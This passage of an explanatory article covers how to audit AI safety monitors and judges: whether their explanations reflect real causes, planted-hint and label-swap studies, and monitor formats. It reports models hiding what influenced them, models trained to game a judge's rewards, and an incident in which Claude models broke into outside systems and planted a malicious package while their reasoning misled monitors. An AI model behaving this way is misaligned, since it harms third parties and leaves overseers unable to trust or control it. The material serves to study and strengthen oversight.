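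A monitor that lists five possible violations with every flag would benefit in the same way, simply by listing more. Wang and colleagues limited this in their tests by allowing only five reasons. DeepSeek's quality rating penalized invented errors but not missed ones, so it favored explanations with fewer claims. An operator who rewards explanations has to count both false claims and omissions, or training will reduce one while increasing the other.

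But the trade-off isn't fixed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a later OpenAI reviewer that can read a project's whole codebase and run its code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

The planted bugs also helped with training. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and models trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did much worse. An operator could similarly plant violations in agents' sessions to train a monitor.

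### When the second judge is wrong too

A second model can catch an invented error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. In the cache program described earlier, the model that wrote the explanation and the model that judged it both relied on the same outdated comment. If the second model's approval were a reward, training would reinforce the false explanation.

A recent example of a shared mistake comes from mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models and entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's own checkers scored its work at about 32 points out of 42, as did a separate jury of models afterwards. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both groups of models gave too much credit to proofs that earned one point each.

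A second model may share many of the monitor's mistakes even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A more capable model doesn't solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of specialized decision models, so a different kind of judge may not help either. These studies measured verdicts, but a model that misjudges a case would also have trouble spotting a false explanation of it.

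DeepSeek's method is exposed to this risk. After retraining, one model could both check proofs and rate analyses. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek labeled new proofs using repeated judgments by models instead of experts' labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

Training can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on a model judge's rewards and, with enough training, learned to produce patterns of text that scored highly even with stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A monitor rewarded by a second model could learn to write explanations that the second model rates highly whether or not they are true. This could account for some of the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, and the second model's ratings can't show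 how much. To find out, experts would have to rate analyses from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

Giving the second model the right answer protects against both problems, because it then only has to compare two texts. Kong and colleagues found 96.7% agreement with experts in their tests, which suggests that this works well, but experts must first write the answers. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to reduce how much people must write. It trains a model on criteria drawn from human critiques, then uses that model to reward critiques of other examples, for which people had recorded only the right choice. Part of the evaluation again relied on a model, since GPT-5.5 judged the quality of the resulting critiques.

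In some tasks, a fixed rule can replace the second model that grades explanations. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image matched its description and, if it didn't, to draw a box around the error. A program scored each box by how much it overlapped the correct one. For one model, verdict accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.1% with this reward, and to 67.0% when another model graded written explanations instead. The researchers write that boxes "outperform" text, but their accuracy figures are nearly equal. The program was about a thousand times faster than the grading model, and it removed the risk that the model being trained would learn to persuade its grader.

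The same experiments showed a weakness in multiplying the rewards. When a verdict is wrong, the product is zero regardless of the model's explanation of the error, so the model learns little about locating errors in the cases it misses. Training the two tasks on separate copies of the examples raised accuracy from 67.1% to 68.0% for that model and from 66.1% to 66.8% for another. These gains are small, and separate training no longer directly penalizes a right verdict with a false reason.

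For a coding monitor, the nearest equivalent of a box is the number of the step where the violation happened. A program could compare that number with the label, but a monitor that wrote "The agent stole passwords at step 14" would earn full reward even if the agent had deleted the database at that step. The operator would also need to check the type of violation, for example by making the monitor choose it from a fixed list.

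All these rewards depend on the explanation's claims about the case, so none of them trains a monitor to report what caused its verdict. The monitor that flagged the deletion because of a file named "passwords_old" would receive full reward for writing that the agent had deleted the customer database without permission.

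## Testing whether the explanation reports what moved the monitor

People can also be wrong about what moved them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

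Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by observing the cause of their choice, so they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. In another of their studies, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so those who had read it seem to have had no better access to its influence.

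Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that introspection concerns only the process of deciding, which is distinct from the causes of the decision. A shopper might accurately report comparing the stockings without knowing why they preferred the pair on the right. But the auditor of a monitor wants to know the cause, so the problem remains.

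An auditor can't find the cause of a monitor's verdict by reading its explanation either, as the "passwords_old" file illustrates. But the auditor can change the case record and run the monitor again with no memory of the first run, which nobody could do with a shopper.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on language models. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but the models didn't mention it in their chains of thought.

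In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, using multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When models learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning, their reasoning acknowledged this in under 2% of cases.

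Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered a question without a hint and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the answer changed to the hinted one, Young counted the model as influenced and had a classifier check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The classifier found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

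These higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the earlier study, and Young's hints were more explicit. The result also depends on the classifier. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main one and compared it with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
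|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search accepted any mention of what the professor believed, while Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. An auditor should decide in advance whether a mention is enough, because "a professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" mentions the hint without admitting its influence.

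Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning in any case. Either way, a reviewer who sees only a monitor's final explanation may miss a cause that appears in its chain of thought.

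Even a perfect score would show only that the explanations mention the planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that mentioning hints often doesn't guarantee that the text includes every important cause.

Judges are a closer match for monitors, because they return a verdict with a short reason. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of answers with made-up labels, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950 than when the dates were reversed, but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing, also without mentioning them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions but only 5% on creative writing, although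 its verdicts shifted by about 30 points on both. An earlier test, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no mention of the labels in any condition.

These are older models, so the rates may not hold for current monitors. The acknowledgment rates also include reasons given for verdicts that the labels didn't affect. A rate of zero still holds for the verdicts that the labels changed, but the 57% doesn't show how often Qwen3-235B mentioned the date when the date had changed its verdict.

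### Changing one detail

An auditor can run a similar test on a monitor:

1. Choose a detail that should not matter under the policy, such as the name of a file the agent never touched.
2. Make two copies of each case record. In one, change the detail to something that might sway the monitor. In the other, change it to something neutral.
3. Run the monitor on the original and both copies with the same settings.
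4. Compare how many verdicts change in each copy. The neutral copy shows how many would change after any small edit.
5. Among the verdicts that changed with the suspect detail, count the explanations that give it as a reason.

Suppose the auditor has 200 sessions in which an agent deleted data without approval. Each record also lists an untouched file called "notes_old". The invented results are:

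| Name of the untouched file | Flags | Passes | Verdicts changed from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes_old (original) | 90 | 110 | |
| drafts_old (neutral) | 90 | 110 | 3 to flag, 3 to pass |
| passwords_old (suspect) | 130 | 70 | 43 to flag, 3 to pass |

Three passes also became flags with the neutral name, so the word "passwords" probably accounts for about 40 of the 43 new flags. Five of the 43 explanations mention the file, an acknowledgment rate of 12% (95% interval about 5% to 24%). The other 38 say that the agent deleted data without the user's approval, which is true and justifies the flag, so all 38 would pass a check against the case record.

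The monitor's miss rate fell from 55% to 35% when the file had the suspicious name. If the auditor's usual test set contained many such names, the monitor would look better at catching deletions than it is.

Without the neutral copy, the auditor would have blamed the word "passwords" for all 43 new flags. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers counted as influenced may have changed for other reasons.

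The test can also miss an influence. If the deletion alone is enough for a flag, adding a suspicious file name won't change the verdict, even if the name alone would also have been enough. To check whether the name matters, the auditor has to remove the deletion or make it permissible.

### Removing the stated reason

The reason given in the 38 explanations is that the user had not approved the deletion. The auditor can test this by adding a message in which the user approves it, keeping the name "passwords_old", and running the monitor again. If the missing approval caused the original verdict, the monitor should now pass the case.

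Suppose 30 of the 38 cases remain flagged and eight become passes. In the 30, the monitor still flags a deletion that the user has approved, so the missing approval wasn't needed for the flag. The other eight flags depended on both the missing approval and the file name, since removing either one produces a pass. Their explanations are incomplete, but they name a real cause. The auditor should also add an unrelated message of the same length to the 38 original records. If that turns two of them into passes, some of the eight may have become passes only because a message was added, regardless of what it said.

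The edit depends on the kind of reason. For explanations that list the words behind a decision, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing those words and checking whether the decision changes. When the stated reason is that something is missing, the auditor has to supply it, as Rastogi (2026) did in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*

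Rastogi had models answer questions by choosing among several candidates, each with a short profile. The models also had to say what was missing from the profile of a candidate they rejected. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, and the model switched to that film. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was about a Chilean football league, or when the sentence about the death was added to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned.

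The results were mixed. In a run with three small models and 387 cases, Rastogi compared the effect of the missing fact with that of an irrelevant sentence in the same profile. Among cases where only one of them made the model choose the edited candidate, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often (95% interval 1.5 to 8.3). Neither a run with three other models nor one with six candidates instead of four showed a clear difference between the two. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. An auditor who edits the passage an explanation cites, without a control, could mistake this kind of effect for proof that the explanation is faithful.

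Two of Rastogi's other findings are useful for planning such a test. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the "missing" fact, so it makes sense to check whether an explanation is grounded before testing its influence. In 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, the script that read the models' answers recorded the option the model had just rejected as the model's choice. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four.

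### Unchanged verdicts with new reasons

A detail can also change a monitor's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) measured effects on verdicts and explanations separately. Five small open models compared two summaries of each of 1,000 documents. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, written by a language model. Two people each compared 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

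The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels on them:

| Condition | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Summary 1 labeled as the work of a language model and Summary 2 as the work of an older extraction program |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Swapped labels first, then the original labels, with a chance to revise the verdict |

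For verdicts, they measured how far the choices moved from those in the Blind condition. For explanations, they looked only at cases where the verdict had stayed the same. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

They also measured how often the wording fitted the label.

Without labels, the judges chose Summary 1 in 46% to 55% of comparisons. With the Truth labels, three of the five chose it every time, and the other two chose it 86% and 75% of the time.

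Explanations changed even when verdicts didn't, with a reported average distance of 0.75 to 0.81. That seems too high, because two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of around zero and so a distance of about 0.5, which would make these explanations less alike than unrelated texts. In another test, where the researchers padded one summary with extra words, the same judges' distances were only 0.14 to 0.18. The larger figure may be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines. The results on wording are easier to interpret. Mistral-7B's explanations fitted the label in about 43% of unchanged verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B's in 25% to 35%, while the other three judges stayed at 10% or below.

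For the database monitor, this would mean flagging a session under either file name but reporting an unapproved deletion under one and password theft under the other. Whether the security team reset passwords would then depend on the file name, even though the verdict stayed the same. An auditor running the file-name test should therefore compare the explanations even when the verdict doesn't change.

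The Flip results are confusing. The judges still chose Summary 1 in 75% to 100% of comparisons, even though it now had the other label. The main text calls this negligible influence because the choices didn't follow the swapped labels, but the appendix calls it strong influence. If the labels really were swapped, their presence may have mattered more than their content. Mistral-7B chose Summary 1 every time under both sets of labels, yet it reversed 76% of its verdicts in the Reveal-After condition. The correction itself may have prompted many of those reversals.

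#### Fixing the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting or citing the passage that supports each note. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. The notes are now locked, and the judge scores each summary using only them.
3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the explanation may refer only to the locked notes.

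With this method, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties, both without labels and with the Truth labels. In the Reveal-After condition, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% when they gave a verdict directly. Asking judges to consider the same four criteria without locking any evidence didn't work nearly as well. When asked this way, Mistral-7B chose Summary 1 in 206 comparisons without labels and in 920 with the Truth labels.

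Most of these pairs were close to ties, so a method that only made judges more cautious would also have scored well. But a monitor must flag a clear violation, such as a deleted database, rather than call it a tie. Before adopting the method, an operator should test it on clear violations and similar harmless cases, and check that the miss rate hasn't risen.

The study's lock was also only an instruction, because the judge's prompt still contained the labels. An operator could enforce it by running the second step separately, with the policy and the quoted passages but not the full case record. The name "passwords_old" could then affect the verdict only by influencing which passages the first step selected.

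### Faithfulness and monitorability

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) argues against assuming that a second reader can use faithful reasoning text to catch mistakes. A behavior is *monitorable* if a particular reader can detect it from a model's reasoning or answer more accurately than a simple baseline. Monitorability therefore depends on the reader's skill as well as on the text.

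In the first study, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, then graded the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human grade in 42% of 59 cases. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside text would cause a memory overflow. The claim was false because the functions involved all stop at the same null character, but the jury accepted it unanimously. A human expert given the same materials agreed with the original human grades much more often than the jury did.

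The jury had all the information it needed and still did badly, so a reader's failure doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. But the evidence that this reasoning was faithful is weak. Removing a pattern in the model's activations linked to identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed between 5 and 11.

The second study used misleading hints from a supposed expert. GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so this result does not show whether the reasoning was faithful. Seven attempts to find a small part of the model responsible for the effect failed.

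*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each mismatch. In one, a model's reasoning openly relied on a misleading hint in the metadata, and the monitor excused this as reasonable. In the other, the final response left out the hint that had influenced it, but the monitor flagged the case.

Li, Ma and colleagues recommend stating which links between a model's computation, its text and the reader's judgment have been tested, and marking the rest as assumptions. In the worked example, an auditor could report that the monitor's explanations are true and justify its flags, but that the file-name test counts against their faithfulness.

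### What activations can add

If an operator can read the monitor's activations, a probe may reveal influences that the explanation leaves out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that forecasts world events from news articles. The researchers removed an article from the prompt and measured how much the forecast and the reasoning changed. In 23% of the cases where the article had mattered most, the forecast changed but the reasoning didn't reflect it. Changes in a probe's output tracked changes in the forecast much better than changes in the reasoning did (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.22). When the researchers added fabricated evidence, the reasoning left out its influence in only 2.9% of cases.

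Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer, using only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

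Such a probe could check every flag without an altered copy of each record. But Mirtaheri and Belkin got their training labels by comparing answers with and without hints, so an auditor would still have to run the file-name test on many cases first. The probe would also detect only the kinds of influence it was trained on.

Finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. For two of the three models that Mirtaheri and Belkin tested, a probe identified the hinted answer more than 86% of the time, and its accuracy stayed high even when the model didn't follow the hint. A probe might likewise find "passwords" in a monitor's activations just because the monitor had read the word. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) makes the same general point and cites a 2025 finding that probes get worse on data unlike their training data.

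A probe may also be detecting only what is already in the explanation's text. In the security study by Li, Ma and colleagues, probes could detect whether the reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability, but ordinary text classifiers did about as well. Changing the activations and checking whether the verdict changes is a better test of cause, provided the auditor compares the result with the effect of random changes. An operator who rents a closed model and receives only its text can't use either method.

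### Does the real cause matter?

Some researchers think faithfulness matters less than it seems. Li, Ma and colleagues write that Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that monitorability is the key property for monitoring a running system. Young reports a similar argument from Baker and colleagues (2025), that reasoning text can remain informative even when it doesn't fully match the computation behind it.

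Applied to a monitor's explanations, the argument would be that a reviewer needs only true claims that justify the verdict. If the agent deleted the customer database without approval, the flag is right and the owner should restore a backup, regardless of what caused the monitor to flag the deletion. This is a good argument for decisions about a single flag. It also covers an appeal in which a person judges the case afresh, because that person decides from the record and the policy.

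The monitor missed 55% of unapproved deletions when the file had an ordinary name, yet the 38 explanations in the worked example suggest that it is good at spotting them. An engineer who trusted those explanations while debugging the monitor would have no reason to look at how it handles file names.

Predicting future errors is a less clear case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its answers to similar questions:

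gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that an outsider lacks, unlike the students' explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's study of the novel.

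However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

An explanation can also predict the monitor's verdicts without giving their real cause. Suppose the monitor reacts to files with "passwords" in their names, and these files usually turn up in sessions with unapproved deletions. The explanation "it flags unapproved deletions" will then predict verdicts fairly well until an agent deletes data without approval in a session that has no such file. Someone who only wants to forecast verdicts on familiar cases can test directly how well the explanations predict them. Knowing the real cause matters more when the cases change.

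Fairness sometimes requires knowing the real cause too. Suppose two users' agents make the same unapproved deletion, but only one user has an old file called "passwords_old", and only that user's agent gets blocked. The monitor's explanation is a true and sufficient answer if the user asks whether the agent broke the rule. But it doesn't explain why the other agent was allowed to continue, and the monitor may not have written an explanation for that case. To find out whether the filename made the difference, the auditor would have to rename the file and run the monitor again.

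## Choosing what the monitor reads and when it explains

A stray file name or a request for an explanation can change a monitor's verdict. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. An explanation written before the verdict can therefore affect it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't change it, but the request for one still can, because it is already in the monitor's instructions. An operator can keep both the explanation and the request out of the decision by recording the verdict first and asking for the explanation in a separate call.

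The same choice arises for everything else in the case record. The monitored model's reasoning and the reported outcome of its work can each help or mislead a monitor.

### Asking only for a verdict

A one-word verdict is fast and cheap, which matters when a monitor has to check every action before it runs. For Claude Code's one-word filter and the reasoning step that follows it, Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' actions and misses on the 52 real overreaching actions:

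| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

In the running example of 100,000 actions a day, 500 of them bad, the filter alone would raise 467 correct flags and about 8,460 false alarms, for a precision of 5%. Adding the reasoning step would leave 415 correct flags and about 400 false alarms, for a precision of 51%. It would let 52 more bad actions through but prevent about 155 false alarms for each of them.

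These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The second step receives only what the filter flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them. Anthropic also tells the filter to err on the side of blocking and gives the second step a different instruction.

The tests by Chegini and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, because they ran the same models with and without reasoning. At their 1% limit on false alarms, a Llama model trained to spot unsafe text caught 13.8% of it with reasoning and 40.0% without. The result depends on the task. When QwQ-32B judged whether answers to one set of medical questions matched their sources, it caught 70.6% of the bad answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79.2% but required running the model twice. An operator with a strict limit on false alarms should compare the modes at that limit, because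 the mode with higher overall accuracy may catch less there.

A verdict without an explanation gives an auditor no reasoning to check, and it can also be worse. The judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) normally wrote a detailed explanation before deciding. When told to give only the verdict, they were generally less consistent on the easier of two test sets. On the harder set, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the best stayed stable or improved slightly.

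A forced one-word answer may not be the model's verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied small open models choosing the better of two answers. Some systems read the verdict from the probabilities of the permitted answers as the first token, even if the model would have written something else. Three Qwen3 models would have begun with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the answer labels. In 924 such cases, the forced reading chose the same position 89.7% of the time after the two answers were swapped, and that position was almost always the first. When the models could write before answering, they chose the same position after the swap 47.5% of the time.

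The forced reading barely changed accuracy in most tests, since the models were close to guessing on those pairs either way. But it would have led an auditor to overstate the models' bias toward the first answer. A monitor that reads one case at a time can't have that bias, though it could have another, such as defaulting to "no". Before relying on one-word verdicts, an operator can check how often the model's most likely first word is a permitted verdict, which needs no labels and very little computing.

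### Explaining before or after the verdict

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats: explanation first, verdict first, and verdict only. Two open models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. Verdict first was the most accurate in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, its explanations supported the verdict more often than explanation-first ones did. Verdict only gave the most repeatable results across five runs of the same case.

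The researchers suggest that an inaccurate explanation can lead a weaker model to a wrong verdict. That would fit the result, but the judges that gave their verdict first also became more lenient, accepting more answers that met the criteria and more that didn't. Three stronger models chose the correct labels by majority vote, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those models.

Giving the verdict first could also make explanations agree better with verdicts without making them more faithful. A monitor that has already written "flag" will tend to write a reason that supports flagging, whether or not that reason influenced the verdict. Explaining first at least allows the stated reason to affect the verdict, although the tests with planted hints showed that models can still leave out what influenced them. Proof-Before-Preference fixes the quoted evidence before scoring, which is a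 stricter version of explaining first.

A model that gives its verdict first sometimes goes on to argue for the opposite one. Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B did this in 15 of the 271 cases where it began with a verdict (5.5%), and Llama-3.1-8B did it in none of 300. An operator who uses the verdict-first format has to decide in advance whether to follow the verdict or the explanation when they conflict, or send such cases to a person.

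Zhang and colleagues did not test asking for the explanation in a separate call. A separate call keeps that request from influencing the verdict and lets the operator ask for explanations only where someone needs them, including for a sample of the cases that the monitor passed.

An explanation from a separate call is a reconstruction, because the second call starts afresh from the record. If the operator asks the monitor to justify a mistaken flag, it may well invent a violation. A question such as "Which actions, if any, broke the policy?" allows the monitor to answer that none did, and the operator can compare the answer with the recorded verdict.

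### Code reviewers who had to give reasons

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) shows how much changing the prompt alone can matter. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one with a bug. The models had to say whether each program met its description, without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no. Another asked for a reason after the verdict, and a third also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was no.

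If a rejection counts as a flag, these are the results on HumanEval, one of the three task sets. Each cell gives the false alarm rate and then the miss rate:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and reason | Verdict, reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 2.4% | 58.5%, 0% | 73.2%, 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2%, 2.4% | 34.1%, 1.2% | 36.0%, 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 8.5% | 23.2%, 7.3% | 34.1%, 5.5% |
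| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3%, 17.1% | 86.6%, 6.7% | 84.1%, 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9%, 6.7% | 31.1%, 14.6% | 48.8%, 4.9% |

The prompts asked for the verdict first. If the models kept to that order, they gave their verdicts before writing their reasons, so these changes in the verdicts must have come from the request for a reason, not from the text of the reason.

Asking for a reason made GPT-4o reject more than twice as many correct programs, but it made Mistral more lenient, so that it missed more than twice as many bugs. Asking for a fix as well raised false alarms for every model on all three task sets compared with the verdict-only prompt, perhaps because a request for a correction suggests that something needs correcting. An operator who wants a monitor to propose a safer action should probably ask for it only after recording the flag. These models are older, so the effects may differ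 in size for current ones.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of them, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without an example to show it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. A monitor that added requirements would hold an agent to rules that aren't in the policy.

The researchers also had GPT-4o check whether each reason supported its verdict. Across more than 1,400 programs, it found unclear or contradictory reasons in about 2% of its own reviews when the review prompt requested a reason, and in about 3% when the prompt also requested a fix. For Gemini's reviews, the share fell from about 13% to 9% with the added request for a fix. GPT-4o may have been lenient with its own writing, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

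GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 reviews, and in 93% of them it rejected a program while describing it as correct. Gemini did so in 147, and in 88% of those it accepted a program while describing a defect. Gemini's pattern is more dangerous in a monitor, because people seldom read the explanation of a pass. A monitoring system could send every pass whose explanation describes a violation to a reviewer, though a second model would have to recognize such explanations.

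Reasons that did support a correct rejection often named the wrong type of bug. Depending on the model and task set, 38% to 75% of them got the type right, while more than 90% described the right symptom, such as incorrect output. Symptoms are much easier to get right because most bugs in these tasks produce incorrect output.

Jin and Chen reduced the false alarms by testing the models' proposed fixes. If the original program passed the tests and the fix changed nothing or made it worse, they overturned the rejection. On HumanEval, the average false alarm rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while misses rose slightly for most models. The method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which an operator judging an agent's deletions doesn't have. The nearest equivalent is to make the monitor name the rule and the action behind each flag, and to check both before anyone acts on the flag.

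### Asking for quoted evidence

A quotation is easier to check than a free explanation, so an operator might expect a monitor that has to quote evidence to make fewer mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared a bare verdict with a verdict plus quoted evidence on AutoMonitor-Bench, and the effect depended on the type of misbehavior:

| Type of misbehavior | Effect of asking for quotations |
|---|---|
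| Explicit safety and permission violations | Noticeably fewer misses, but sharply more false alarms |
| Answers swayed by a hint or bias | Little change, with many misses and few false alarms either way |
| Specification gaming | Larger differences between models |

Explicit violations leave text that is easy to quote, such as a dangerous command. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking monitors for a quotation leads them to read too much into such text when the response is harmless. When a hint has swayed an answer, its influence may not show in any single sentence because it is spread through the reasoning. In that case, asking for a quotation doesn't help.

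Requiring the monitor to give evidence only when it flags an action may also have added to the false alarms, by directing its search toward incriminating text. An operator could require the monitor to quote evidence when it passes an action too, such as the message in which the user approved the deletion. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only for rules under which a specific fact, such as an approval, makes the action acceptable.

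Quotations suit the case of the deleted database because the command and the user's request are both short passages in the record. The operator would still need to measure false alarms on sessions where the user had approved a deletion.

### Reading the monitored model's reasoning

An agent's chain of thought can show why the agent took an action, which may not be clear from the action alone. But it can also contain the agent's mistakes about its situation, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought may adopt them.

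In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to attack a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

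Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents. One monitor worked offline, reviewing records instead of blocking actions as they happened. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

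In another incident, an internal research model broke into the systems of companies that had nothing to do with the test. The same monitor would have flagged this session, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm and described it. The monitor flagged nothing in the messages, tool calls and results, so removing the reasoning would have hidden this incident, even though it would have exposed the first. Anthropic notes that it is hard to tell from the record alone that the model had harmed anyone.

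The monitor in Claude Code, which never reads the agent's reasoning, showed a similar pattern. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's session looked like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow.

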